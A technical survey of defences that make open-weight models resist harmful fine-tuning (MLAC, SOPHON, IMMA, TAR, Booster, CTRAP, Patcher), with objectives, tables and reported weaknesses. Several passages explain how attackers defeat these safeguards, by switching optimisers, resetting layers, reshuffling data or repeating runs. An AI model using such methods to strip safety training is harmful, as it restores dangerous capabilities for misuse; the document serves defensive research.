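A model can have a high loss on a harmful task and still contain the information needed to do it. Suppose the task has two equally common classes, and the adapted model always gives the correct one a probability of 1%. Its loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6, whereas a model that guesses has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The outer loop would score the first model much higher, even though its outputs identify the correct class every time. An attacker can reduce the loss to 0.01 just by swapping the two labels.

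To prevent this, MLAC can calibrate the attacker's outputs before scoring them. After each inner step, it finds the matrix $W$, with entries between −1 and 1, that minimizes the harmful loss on the scoring batch when multiplied by the model's outputs. This is a convex problem, so software can solve it exactly and differentiate through the solution.

If the labels are flipped, calibration finds a $W$ that flips them back, so the defender gains nothing. Calibration can also set $W$ to zero, which gives both classes a probability of one half. The calibrated loss therefore can never exceed 0.69, and the defender can reach that limit only by making the outputs uninformative, which should be the defender's goal.

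### What one simulated step asks for

We can see what kind of parameters the reversed objective favours by taking a single inner step with learning rate $\alpha$ and leaving aside the attacker's head. The harmful part of the objective is then to minimise $-\mathcal{L}_h\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big)$. For small $\alpha$, the expansion used for MLDG, with the harmful loss in both roles, gives

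$$-\mathcal{L}_h\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big)\approx-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\alpha\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|^2$$

The defender therefore looks for parameters where the harmful loss is high and its gradient is small, as on a plateau. MAML's objective for the same step has the opposite signs, so it favours a low loss with a steep slope. Without the inner step, the defender's objective is just $-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$, which doesn't distinguish a plateau from a steep slope at the same height.

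Two one-parameter losses show the difference. The bowl is $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, starting at $\theta=1.41$. The plateau is $1-e^{-\theta^2/2}$, starting at $\theta=3$. Both have their minimum at zero and start with a loss of about 0.99, but the starting gradient is 1.41 on the bowl and 0.03 on the plateau. The table gives the loss during plain gradient descent with $\alpha=0.5$.

| Loss | Start | After 1 step | After 16 steps | After 31 steps |
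|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plateau | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The plateau holds for 16 steps and is gone by the 31st, because each step moves the parameters to a point where the loss is slightly steeper. A flat region around the released parameters delays an attack, and the length of the delay depends on how far that region extends.

How much the plateau slows the attacker also depends on the optimiser. If every step on the plateau had a fixed length of 0.5 instead of shrinking with the gradient, the attacker would reach the minimum in six steps. Adam rescales its steps in a similar way, so a small gradient slows it much less than it slows plain gradient descent.

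If the attacker trains on one batch and the defender scores on another, the squared gradient becomes the inner product of the two batches' gradients. The defender then tries to lower this inner product, so that what the attacker learns from one batch does not carry over to the other, whereas MLDG and Reptile try to raise it. The first-order approximation keeps half of the pressure towards flatness, just as it keeps half of MAML's agreement term.

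Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, derive a similar result for a harmful step of fixed length $\rho$, which lowers the loss by about $\rho\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\|$, and penalise this decrease directly. That penalty alone would also be low at the harmful task's minimum, where the gradient is zero, so they combine it with ordinary safety training that keeps the harmful loss high.

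Nguyen and colleagues tested the flatness penalty on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. When the model had received only ordinary safety training beforehand, 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful after fine-tuning. The flatness penalty lowered this to 10.4%, and adding terms that distort the loss's curvature lowered it to 3.7%. This is good evidence that flatness helps against a modest amount of harmful data. They say the defence slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

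### Blocking gender and keeping profession

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify each person's profession, and the task to block was to identify their gender. The researchers chose these tasks mainly because a suitable dataset existed, but they point out that a government could use similar classifiers to find members of a persecuted group.

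On the original biographies, a randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so pre-training could add little. The researchers therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", which made the task harder.

The researchers ran MLAC for 50,000 steps and then attacked the resulting model. Each attacker had a small set of biographies that the defence had not trained on. It made 50 attempts to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to freeze. The attacker could compare these attempts on the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with so little data would not have. The researchers repeated the search with six random seeds, each with a different subset of the data.

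After fine-tuning, the MLAC model was about as good at identifying gender as a random network, with every amount of data tested. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during training was enough, although the attackers took up to 1,000. Without the simulated steps and calibration, the method is the same as an older technique, adversarial censoring, which trains the body so that a gender classifier fails on its current features. This version gave no protection. Calibration helped only a little on average, so the comparison supports the claim that the protection comes mainly from simulating the attack.

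The jump from 16 steps to 1,000 is encouraging, but it is a milder test than it looks because the attackers had few examples. Repeating those examples adds no new information about the task, so an attacker with a large dataset could get more out of 1,000 steps.

The blocked model also remained good at identifying professions. After fine-tuning on a few labelled biographies, it did better than ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues note that this comparison favours MLAC, which had already trained on professions. They did not test whether the model could still learn other harmless tasks, which would matter more than any single task to a developer publishing a general-purpose model.

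The experiment covers one small model and one harmful task that the defender knew in advance. All the attackers used ordinary fine-tuning, and none added new layers to the network or reset part of it to escape the plateau. Henderson and colleagues expect that resetting would work but would erase some of what the model learned in pre-training. They also warn against overconfidence in the method and leave larger models to later work. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR for large language models.

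### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the reversed structure to image models. It alternates between updates that simulate fine-tuning on a restricted task and make the results worse, and updates that train on the original task to preserve performance there. Each simulated fine-tuning run lasts 50 steps and uses Adam, with a learning rate drawn at random from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$ and a batch size from 50 to 250. Some runs keep the whole network, while others replace its last layer. SOPHON adds up the errors after every step and uses the first-order approximation for the outer update.

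Deng and colleagues found that simply maximising the usual loss made training break down. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, grows as the model gets worse, so each outer step tends to be larger than the last. In their failed runs, the loss fluctuated or became undefined (NaN). The bowl in the earlier example has the same problem, because moving further from its minimum always raises the loss, so the defender's objective has no best point.

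They therefore replaced the loss in the outer loop with one whose gradient shrinks as the defence succeeds, and proposed two options for classifiers. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, inverse cross-entropy minimises $-\ln(1-\hat{y})$, which levels off as $\hat{y}$ approaches zero. The other loss pushes the model towards giving all classes the same probability. It needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on the restricted images, whereas inverse cross-entropy can block one task, such as identifying race from photographs of faces, without blocking others. With only two classes, though, inverse cross-entropy would reward the model for flipping the labels, which the equal-probability loss avoids.

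The main test used an image classifier trained on ten ImageNet classes. The restricted task was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, so guessing would score 10%. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs (5,000 steps) of fine-tuning. Non-transferable learning is an earlier defence that lowers performance on the restricted task without simulating fine-tuning.

| Starting point | New last layer only | Whole network | Whole network, new last layer |
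|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.5% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Non-transferable learning | 56.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 10.4% | 15.2% | 13.3% |

A network trained from scratch scored 62.7%, so by this test the SOPHON model was a much worse starting point for the attacker than an untrained network. Non-transferable learning gave no protection once the attacker fine-tuned the whole network, just as adversarial censoring failed on the biographies. SOPHON reduced the model's accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%.

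SOPHON also worked on a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model's loss on photographs of faces was 0.705 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. On its original images, the loss rose only from 0.478 to 0.500.

The attacks in the table used an optimiser with momentum, which does not rescale its steps to make up for small gradients. Accuracy also stayed near 10% with a close variant of that optimiser, but it rose with three optimisers that do rescale their steps, including Adam. Attackers using Adam or Adadelta did better than training from scratch when they continued for 50 epochs. These results would be expected if SOPHON had found a plateau, although Deng and colleagues did not measure the gradients. The simulated attacks had also used Adam, but simulating 50 steps with it did not protect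 against thousands of steps.

### Immunising text-to-image models

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) had already used a two-level objective to protect Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions. Other methods can erase a concept, such as an artist's style, from such a model, but the erased concept is easy to restore. Zheng and Yeh restored concepts with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the network's weights.

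IMMA's inner loop takes one gradient step towards learning the target concept. The outer loop changes the layers that connect text to image so that the loss after this step is higher. One step is too few to imitate a whole attack, so the simulated attacker starts each round where the last one ended. When Zheng and Yeh reset the attacker every round, the released model could still learn the concept.

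IMMA was tested on ten kinds of object by checking whether an image classifier recognised them in the generated pictures. After the object was erased from the model, the classifier recognised it in 1.3% of pictures on average. Three epochs of LoRA fine-tuning raised this to 45.5%, but only to 2.2% if IMMA had been applied first. For artistic styles, all 30 people in a user study judged the unprotected model's pictures to be closer to the originals than the protected model's.

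The protection also reduced average recognition of the nine other objects from 70.6% to 49.3%. Unlike the objectives of MLAC and SOPHON, IMMA's has no term for other concepts, which may explain much of the damage. Maximising the loss without the inner loop was worse still and ruined the model for other concepts.

Results also varied with the attacker's method. IMMA was less effective against DreamBooth, which teaches a model a specific object by fine-tuning its weights on a few photographs. On two of the ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, the protected model's pictures were slightly closer to the target than the unprotected model's. Another method, Textual Inversion, learns only a new word and doesn't change the network's weights. However, sample pictures suggest that a defence trained against either method also works against the other.

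IMMA protects against one concept at a time, but a developer may want to block hundreds. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) applied IMMA to cars, castles and guitars in turn and found that the model then generated other concepts less well. The paper proposes a method that handles several concepts together.

Blocking one task without harming another may sometimes be impossible. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied a linear model to which an attacker adds a new last layer, training only that layer. Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others, so the paper defines a model as immunised if it makes this imbalance much larger for the harmful task but not for the original one. If the two datasets vary along the same directions, in the same order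 of importance, no model can achieve the best result for both aims.

In this setting, the curvature depends on the inputs and not on the labels. Two tasks on the same texts, such as predicting gender and profession from the biographies, would therefore have identical curvature, and this method could not block one without blocking the other. MLAC blocked only the gender task by using a nonlinear network, which can discard the features that indicate gender and keep those that indicate profession. This is harder when the harmful task needs the same features as the useful one.

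## How has this defence been built for large models?

MLAC protected a very small language model against one harmful task. Protecting a model with billions of parameters is harder, because every round of training has to include a fine-tuning run on the whole model. The protected model also has to stay useful for a huge range of tasks instead of just one. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues addressed both problems in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* with a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks they tried on one model, but it made the model noticeably worse at general questions. Other defences also simulate an attack, but differ in what they require of the attacked model and in how long the simulated attack lasts.

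### How TAR trains the model

TAR is designed to resist attackers who have the parameters and can change them freely, but only within a limited compute budget, such as 500 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could use a large part of the compute that pre-training took, because such attackers could train their own unprotected model.

TAR can strengthen two kinds of safeguard. Knowledge restriction is meant to leave the model unable to answer expert questions on a dangerous subject, such as biosecurity. Refusal training is meant to make it decline harmful requests.

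Training starts by installing a safeguard that only has to work before an attack. For knowledge restriction, TAR gives each token a fixed random vector and trains the model until its activations on dangerous text point towards these vectors. Ordinary next-token training on harmless text continues at the same time, so that the rest of the model's knowledge survives. Tamper-resistance training follows, with 750 rounds like this one:

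1. Pick a simulated attack at random from a small set. For biosecurity there are six, which combine three sources of training text with two learning rates.
2. Fine-tune the model on that text for 64 steps, starting from the current parameters $\theta$.
3. At regular points along the run, such as every fourth step, compute a tamper-resistance loss for the attacked model on a separate batch of dangerous text.
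4. Compute a retain loss on harmless text, using $\theta$ itself.
5. Take an outer step on $\theta$ to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+\|h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}\|^2\big)$$

The first term measures how poorly the attacks have worked. In the second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss on harmless text, $h_\theta$ is the model's internal activations on that text, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is those of a reference copy from before this stage. The squared distance keeps the model's activations close to the reference copy's. It constrains the model much more tightly than the next-token loss does, because each token has thousands of activations but only one loss. Tamirisa and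 colleagues found that this preserved general ability well.

The outer step uses the straight-through estimator, so it treats the displacement from $\theta$ to the attacked parameters as a constant, as first-order MAML does. Software can therefore compute the gradient at each scored point, add it to a running total and discard the intermediate results. TAR also treats each scored point as the end of a shorter attack. Scoring every fourth step of a 64-step run gives 16 attacks, of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps. Running these separately would take 544 steps, though attacks that share a run are less varied. Even with these shortcuts, training an 8-billion-parameter model took eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each.

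### Why raising the attacker's loss was not enough

MLAC trains the model to keep the attacker's loss high. For a language model, this loss is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise it, the loss became very high in the first few steps of the simulated attack but was low in the later ones, so the attacker recovered after a few steps.

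One reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the average. Suppose the outer loop scores a run at 16 points. If the loss is 100 at the first two points and 2 at the other fourteen, the average is 14.25. If the model instead gives every token the same probability, the loss is 11.76 at every point, because Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and $\ln 128{,}256 = 11.76$. The outer loop would score the first result higher, although that model would be far more useful to an attacker because its loss falls to 2.

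TAR therefore maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $j$ runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over these tokens, and it reaches its maximum of 11.76 only when all are equally likely. Because of this limit, a very high value at one scored point can't make up for a low one elsewhere, and the average reaches 11.76 only if every point does. By the end of training, entropy was high throughout the simulated run.

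The missing upper limit is probably not the full explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to the same language model, and they capped the attacker's cross-entropy loss at 11.76. After attack, that model still answered 50.6% of biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and it had lost more general knowledge than the TAR model.

The attacker's outputs can have a high cross-entropy and still contain information about which token is correct, so Henderson and colleagues calibrated them. The outputs contain no such information when all tokens are equally likely.

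The effect lasted well beyond the simulated 64 steps. In one 1,000-step biosecurity attack, entropy stayed close to its maximum for about 200 steps, and the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7. A model protected by an ordinary unlearning method, without a simulated attack, recovered its knowledge within 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the loss higher for longer.

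For refusal, TAR uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which falls as a refusal becomes more likely relative to a harmful answer. Maximising entropy would instead train the model to answer harmful requests with noise. The simulated attacker trains the model on harmful answers, and the outer loop adjusts the starting parameters so that the model is still more likely to refuse after the attack.

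### What TAR achieved on Llama 3

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the model's dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the material itself. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a broad exam-style test, excluding the subjects related to the restricted one.

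The scores after attack are averages over 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning method, and most lasted 500 steps. The best alternative in the table is LLMU, an unlearning method.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
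| LLMU, before attack | 29.9% | 30.1% | 27.6% |
| LLMU, after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

Before an attack, LLMU restricted knowledge almost as well as TAR, but attackers recovered most of it. After the average attack, the model trained with TAR still scored close to chance on chemical security and cybersecurity, and about ten points above chance on biosecurity. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average.

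Developers can preserve more general knowledge by accepting weaker protection. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on dangerous knowledge after attack. The larger weight lowered the dangerous-knowledge score by 4.7 points but also lowered the general-knowledge score by 7.8 points, which many developers would consider a bad trade-off.

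When training used only the initial safeguard, biosecurity accuracy was 27.3% before attack and 61.6% after. When it used only the simulated attacks, accuracy was 47.3% before and 35.5% after. The resistance to fine-tuning therefore comes almost entirely from simulating attacks, while the initial safeguard matters when someone uses the released model without fine-tuning it.

TAR protected refusal much less. After fine-tuning on a set of harmful conversations, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the original Llama model, averaged over five attacks. Before any fine-tuning, such prompts succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against the original model (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. A developer would therefore release a model that is less safe and less capable for most users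 to make it slightly more resistant to an attacker. Refusal training ran for only 100 rounds, which may explain part of the poor result.

### Weaknesses that the developers report

An average can hide a successful attack. If 24 of the biosecurity attacks had ended at 32% and two had recovered the full 70.5%, the average would still have been 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's protection varied against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. Two of the 26 attacks trained only on harmless text, which also makes the average look somewhat better.

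The protection depends on which attacks the developer thinks to simulate. Attacks that mix harmless and dangerous text had broken earlier versions of TAR. When the training set left them out, these attacks brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7%. Including them reduced this to 29.7% and lowered the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses, but a developer can patch only the weaknesses found before release.

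Where TAR kept dangerous knowledge low, the attack also left the model with little general knowledge. This hurts the attacker, but it could also hurt an innocent user whose fine-tuning data includes some restricted material. Fine-tuning on clean data still works. Training on economics texts raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while biosecurity accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

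Tests by independent researchers also revealed two faults in the first released version. The supposedly harmless training text contained much dangerous material, which left the model vulnerable to some prompts. Because of an error in a software library, the test attacks also presented their data only in orders that had already come up in training. After correcting both faults, Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection held for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks, but that at 1,000 steps it depended on the order of the data. This is worrying because an attacker can easily reshuffle the data.

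"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" says that TAR covers only attacks by supervised fine-tuning, that larger models will need training that uses less compute, and that attackers can eventually get around any defence of this kind. A developer can't recall a published model once that happens.

### What other defences require after the attack

TAR is one of many such defences. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, classify fifteen of them, twelve of which date from 2025 or later. They distinguish two strategies. Anchoring defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and self-destruction defences let it learn but damage its general ability in the process. Twelve of the fifteen are mainly anchoring defences, including MLAC and TAR. (Henderson and colleagues had called MLAC's models "self-destructing", but by this definition they are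 not.)

The classification also sorts the defences by the form of their training objective, which the paper calls a loss template. All four templates start from a standard alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, which keeps the released model safe and useful.

| Template | What it adds to the alignment loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Safety must survive any small change to parameters or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
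| Information removal | Activations on harmful text must lose their useful structure | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model must meet some requirement after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Learning harmful behaviour must damage useful behaviour | SEAM, SDD |

The look-ahead template is the two-level structure of MAML:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta'=\text{simulated attack on }\theta$$

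Here $R$ is a penalty on the attacked model, and it can serve very different aims. The methods below all train the released model to be safe but differ in $R$.

**Booster** requires that the harmful loss hardly falls. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate one harmful step of fixed length $\alpha$ and penalise the decrease it causes:

$$R=\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|}\right)$$

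In the earlier example, a step of length 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.58 on the bowl and by 0.03 on the plateau, so Booster's penalty strongly favours the plateau. Like the flatness penalty of Nguyen and colleagues, it needs safety training alongside it to keep the harmful loss high.

Booster uses a first-order approximation, which loses less here than it does in MAML. For a small step, the penalty is about $\alpha\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\|$, and its gradient is about $\alpha H\nabla\mathcal{L}_h/\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_h\|$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the harmful loss. The approximation subtracts the harmful gradient after the step from the one before it, which gives the same expression. With an ordinary gradient step, as in MLAC, the approximation would keep only half of the pressure towards flatness. Each update takes three gradient computations, one on safe answers and two on harmful ones.

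Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload, some of which may be harmful. They report that it lowered the average harmfulness score after fine-tuning by up to 17.3% compared with Vaccine and up to 20.1% compared with RepNoise, with about the same accuracy on the customer's task. Defending a model is easier in this setting than when its parameters are released, because the company controls the fine-tuning.

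***Antibody*** (2026) also trains for parameters around which the loss on harmful examples is flat. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, $R$ also includes the model's loss on a generic refusal after the simulated step. This term is meant to keep the model refusing after the step has changed it, which flatness alone doesn't target. The full method then gives harmful examples less weight during the customer's fine-tuning. Only a company that runs the fine-tuning can do this, so the weighting can't protect an open-weight model.

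**AntiDote** requires safety under generated changes to the weights. Instead of running fine-tuning, it trains a second network to produce harmful LoRA matrices, or patches. The second network adjusts its patches to the model's activations. Training alternates between making the patches more harmful and making the model safe with the patches in place:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)$$

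where $\delta$ ranges over the patches that the network can produce. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under the robust-basin template in their table but discuss it as a look-ahead defence. It has features of both, because the patches are changes to the weights that need no fine-tuning run, but the network learns to imitate what an attacker would want. A trained network can produce a patch far more quickly than 64 steps of fine-tuning, but it may miss changes that real fine-tuning would make, particularly if the attacker updates all the weights.

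**CTRAP** requires the loss of general ability. *CTRAP* (2025) simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to respond to ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. Its penalty is

$$R=\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}$ is low when the model outputs the error token. The released model should behave normally, because the penalty applies only after the step. In the tests in *CTRAP*, fine-tuning on harmful data taught the model harmful answers but degraded its general ability, while fine-tuning on harmless data left both unchanged. A mixture of the two did the same damage more slowly.

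The damage may be too small to deter an attacker. When Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned a CTRAP-protected version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, its harmfulness score rose from 0.03 to 0.52, while its accuracy on general tests fell only from 57% to 50%. They had no comparable test of Antibody or AntiDote.

### Defences that simulate no attack

RepNoise trains the model so that its activations on harmful answers look like random noise, which should leave little structure for the harmful gradient to use. TAR's initial safeguard does something similar, and by itself gave little protection against fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues compared how well models refused harmful prompts after an attack, the prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise model. This is no better than the 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3, though the RepNoise model was a version of the older Llama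 2.

SEAM trains the harmful gradient $g_h$ and the gradient of the loss on useful tasks, $g_c$, to point in opposite directions. Following the harmful gradient downhill should then make the model worse at useful tasks. SEAM runs no attack, but the Taylor expansion used for MLDG shows that it is closely related to CTRAP. After a small harmful step, the loss on useful tasks is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta-\alpha g_h)\approx\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)-\alpha\, g_c\cdot g_h$$

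so the loss rises if the two gradients oppose each other. SEAM trains for that condition directly, while CTRAP takes the step and trains on the outcome. MLDG uses the same inner product with the opposite sign.

Defences that simulate an attack therefore differ less sharply from those that don't than the templates suggest. The effect of one small simulated step depends only on the gradients at the released parameters and how those gradients change nearby, and a defence can often control both without simulating the step. A long simulated attack also covers the parameters an attacker would reach much later. If simulation has an advantage, it should appear mainly in methods that simulate many steps.

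### How long the simulated attack has to be

Long simulations are expensive because most methods run a new attack for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces Patcher, which uses each simulated attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total displacement $\delta$ of the parameters. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

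$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts and $\alpha$ is one half. The model should therefore respond safely both as released and after the displacement. After that, Patcher simulates a new attack, and it repeats the cycle 15 times.

First-order MAML treats the displacement as constant for one outer step, while Patcher treats it as constant for 1,000. Patcher therefore needs only 15 attacks of 300 steps each over its 15,000 outer steps, or 4,500 attack steps in total. Running a new attack for every outer step would take 4.5 million. Patcher's training took 2.25 hours, compared with 2.5 for TAR, 3.3 for Booster and one hour for ordinary safety training.

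Patcher gave little protection when its simulated attacks ran for 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks lengthened to 300 steps, then levelled off. The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and attacks of 2,000 steps that updated all its weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the attacked model answered harmfully.

| Source of the attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | Patcher |
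|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (also the source for the simulated attacks) | 56.0% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

Patcher did best in every row, but its advantage over ordinary safety training shrank from 38 points to 5 when the attacker used Toxic-DPO. A long simulation seems to help most when its data resemble the attacker's. Booster was about as vulnerable as ordinary safety training, perhaps because one simulated step is a poor guide to the effect of 2,000 real ones. TAR's result is harder to explain, because it did much worse than ordinary safety training here but slightly better than the original model in the Llama 3 tests. The models and attacks differed, and TAR's settings may also have been poor, since this comparison comes from a competing method's paper.

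The paper offers a theoretical reason for longer simulations. Suppose the real attack has $T_{\text{test}}$ steps and the simulated one has $T_{\text{train}}$, and that both use plain gradient descent on the same data with a small learning rate $\eta$. The relative error in the defender's gradient is then at most about

$$\eta\big(M_-T_{\text{test}}+M_+G\,(T_{\text{test}}-T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

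where $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the harmful and safe losses curve, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second part vanishes when the two attacks have the same length. The first part remains, because it comes from ignoring second derivatives.

This supports longer simulations but doesn't account for the size of the effect. For a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps shortens the gap by only 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700, yet most of the improvement came in that range. The formula also doesn't explain why the gains stop at 300. The paper suggests that the simulated and real attacks diverge because they use different data, a case the theory excludes.

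By the same theory, reusing a displacement adds only a smaller error, of order $\eta^2$, but in practice longer reuse weakened the defence. On the prompts used in the table, the attacker's success rate was 8.8% when Patcher used each displacement for 200 steps, 11.0% for 500 and 18.2% for 1,000.

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, compare short and long simulations more directly, on an image generator. Artists can add faint noise to pictures before publishing them, to make it harder for a generator to edit or imitate their work. Kang and colleagues consider how a company could support this by changing its generator. They train the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the part that compresses and reconstructs pictures, to turn a protected picture into a high-contrast pattern, which ruins any edit. An attacker with the parameters can fine-tune the encoder so that the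 autoencoder reconstructs protected pictures normally again.

The defence uses first-order meta-learning with an inner loop of three to five steps. The long version also simulates one whole epoch of the attack at the start of each training epoch, records how the parameters shift, and starts every short inner loop from the shifted parameters. As in Patcher, this avoids repeating the long simulation for every update.

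They measured protection as the visual difference between an edit of a protected picture and an edit of the original. Without protective training, the difference is 0.225, so they counted the protection as removed once the difference fell to that level. Fidelity, measured in decibels, is how closely the new autoencoder reproduces the old one's output on ordinary pictures, and higher is better.

| Training | Protection before attack | After 20 epochs of attack | Epochs until removed | Fidelity |
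|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective training only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

The short simulation added no resistance. To find out why, Kang and colleagues compared the displacements from the simulations with that of a real attack. Five simulated steps covered only 4% of the distance that the real attack covered in ten epochs, while the one-epoch simulation covered 59%. The two simulations differed less in direction, with cosines of 0.17 and 0.20 to the real attack's displacement. The short simulation therefore failed mainly because it stayed close to the starting point, where the attacker spends very little time.

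This may also explain why no single number of steps is enough in every study. MLAC simulated 16 steps, TAR 64 and Patcher 300, but how far the weights move also depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the data. Comparing displacements, as Kang and colleagues did, is a better way to judge whether a simulation is long enough than counting steps.

The long simulation lowered fidelity by about five decibels, a loss that would affect everyone who uses the generator. A second training run with the same settings kept a protection score of 0.495, compared with 0.622 in the first, and one of the 100 test pictures never had any protection. Kang and colleagues tested a single form of attack, with fixed settings and no attempt to exploit the defence, and they call the result a delay rather than security.

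Protection also depended on a term in the training objective that penalises the attacked model when its reconstruction of a protected picture comes too close to the original. Removing this term but keeping the long simulation reduced the protection score after 20 epochs from 0.622 to 0.161.

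## Does the resistance last when the attack differs from the simulated ones?

A defence such as TAR trains the model against a sample of attacks, but the real attacker acts after release and can try many attacks and keep the best one. The attacker therefore chooses the distribution shift that the model faces.

An attacker can repeat an attack and needs only one run to succeed. If each independent run succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ runs succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. A defence that holds in 70% of runs would therefore fail at least once in five runs with a probability of about 83%.

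### Running the same attack again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the developers' own released TAR and RepNoise models. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

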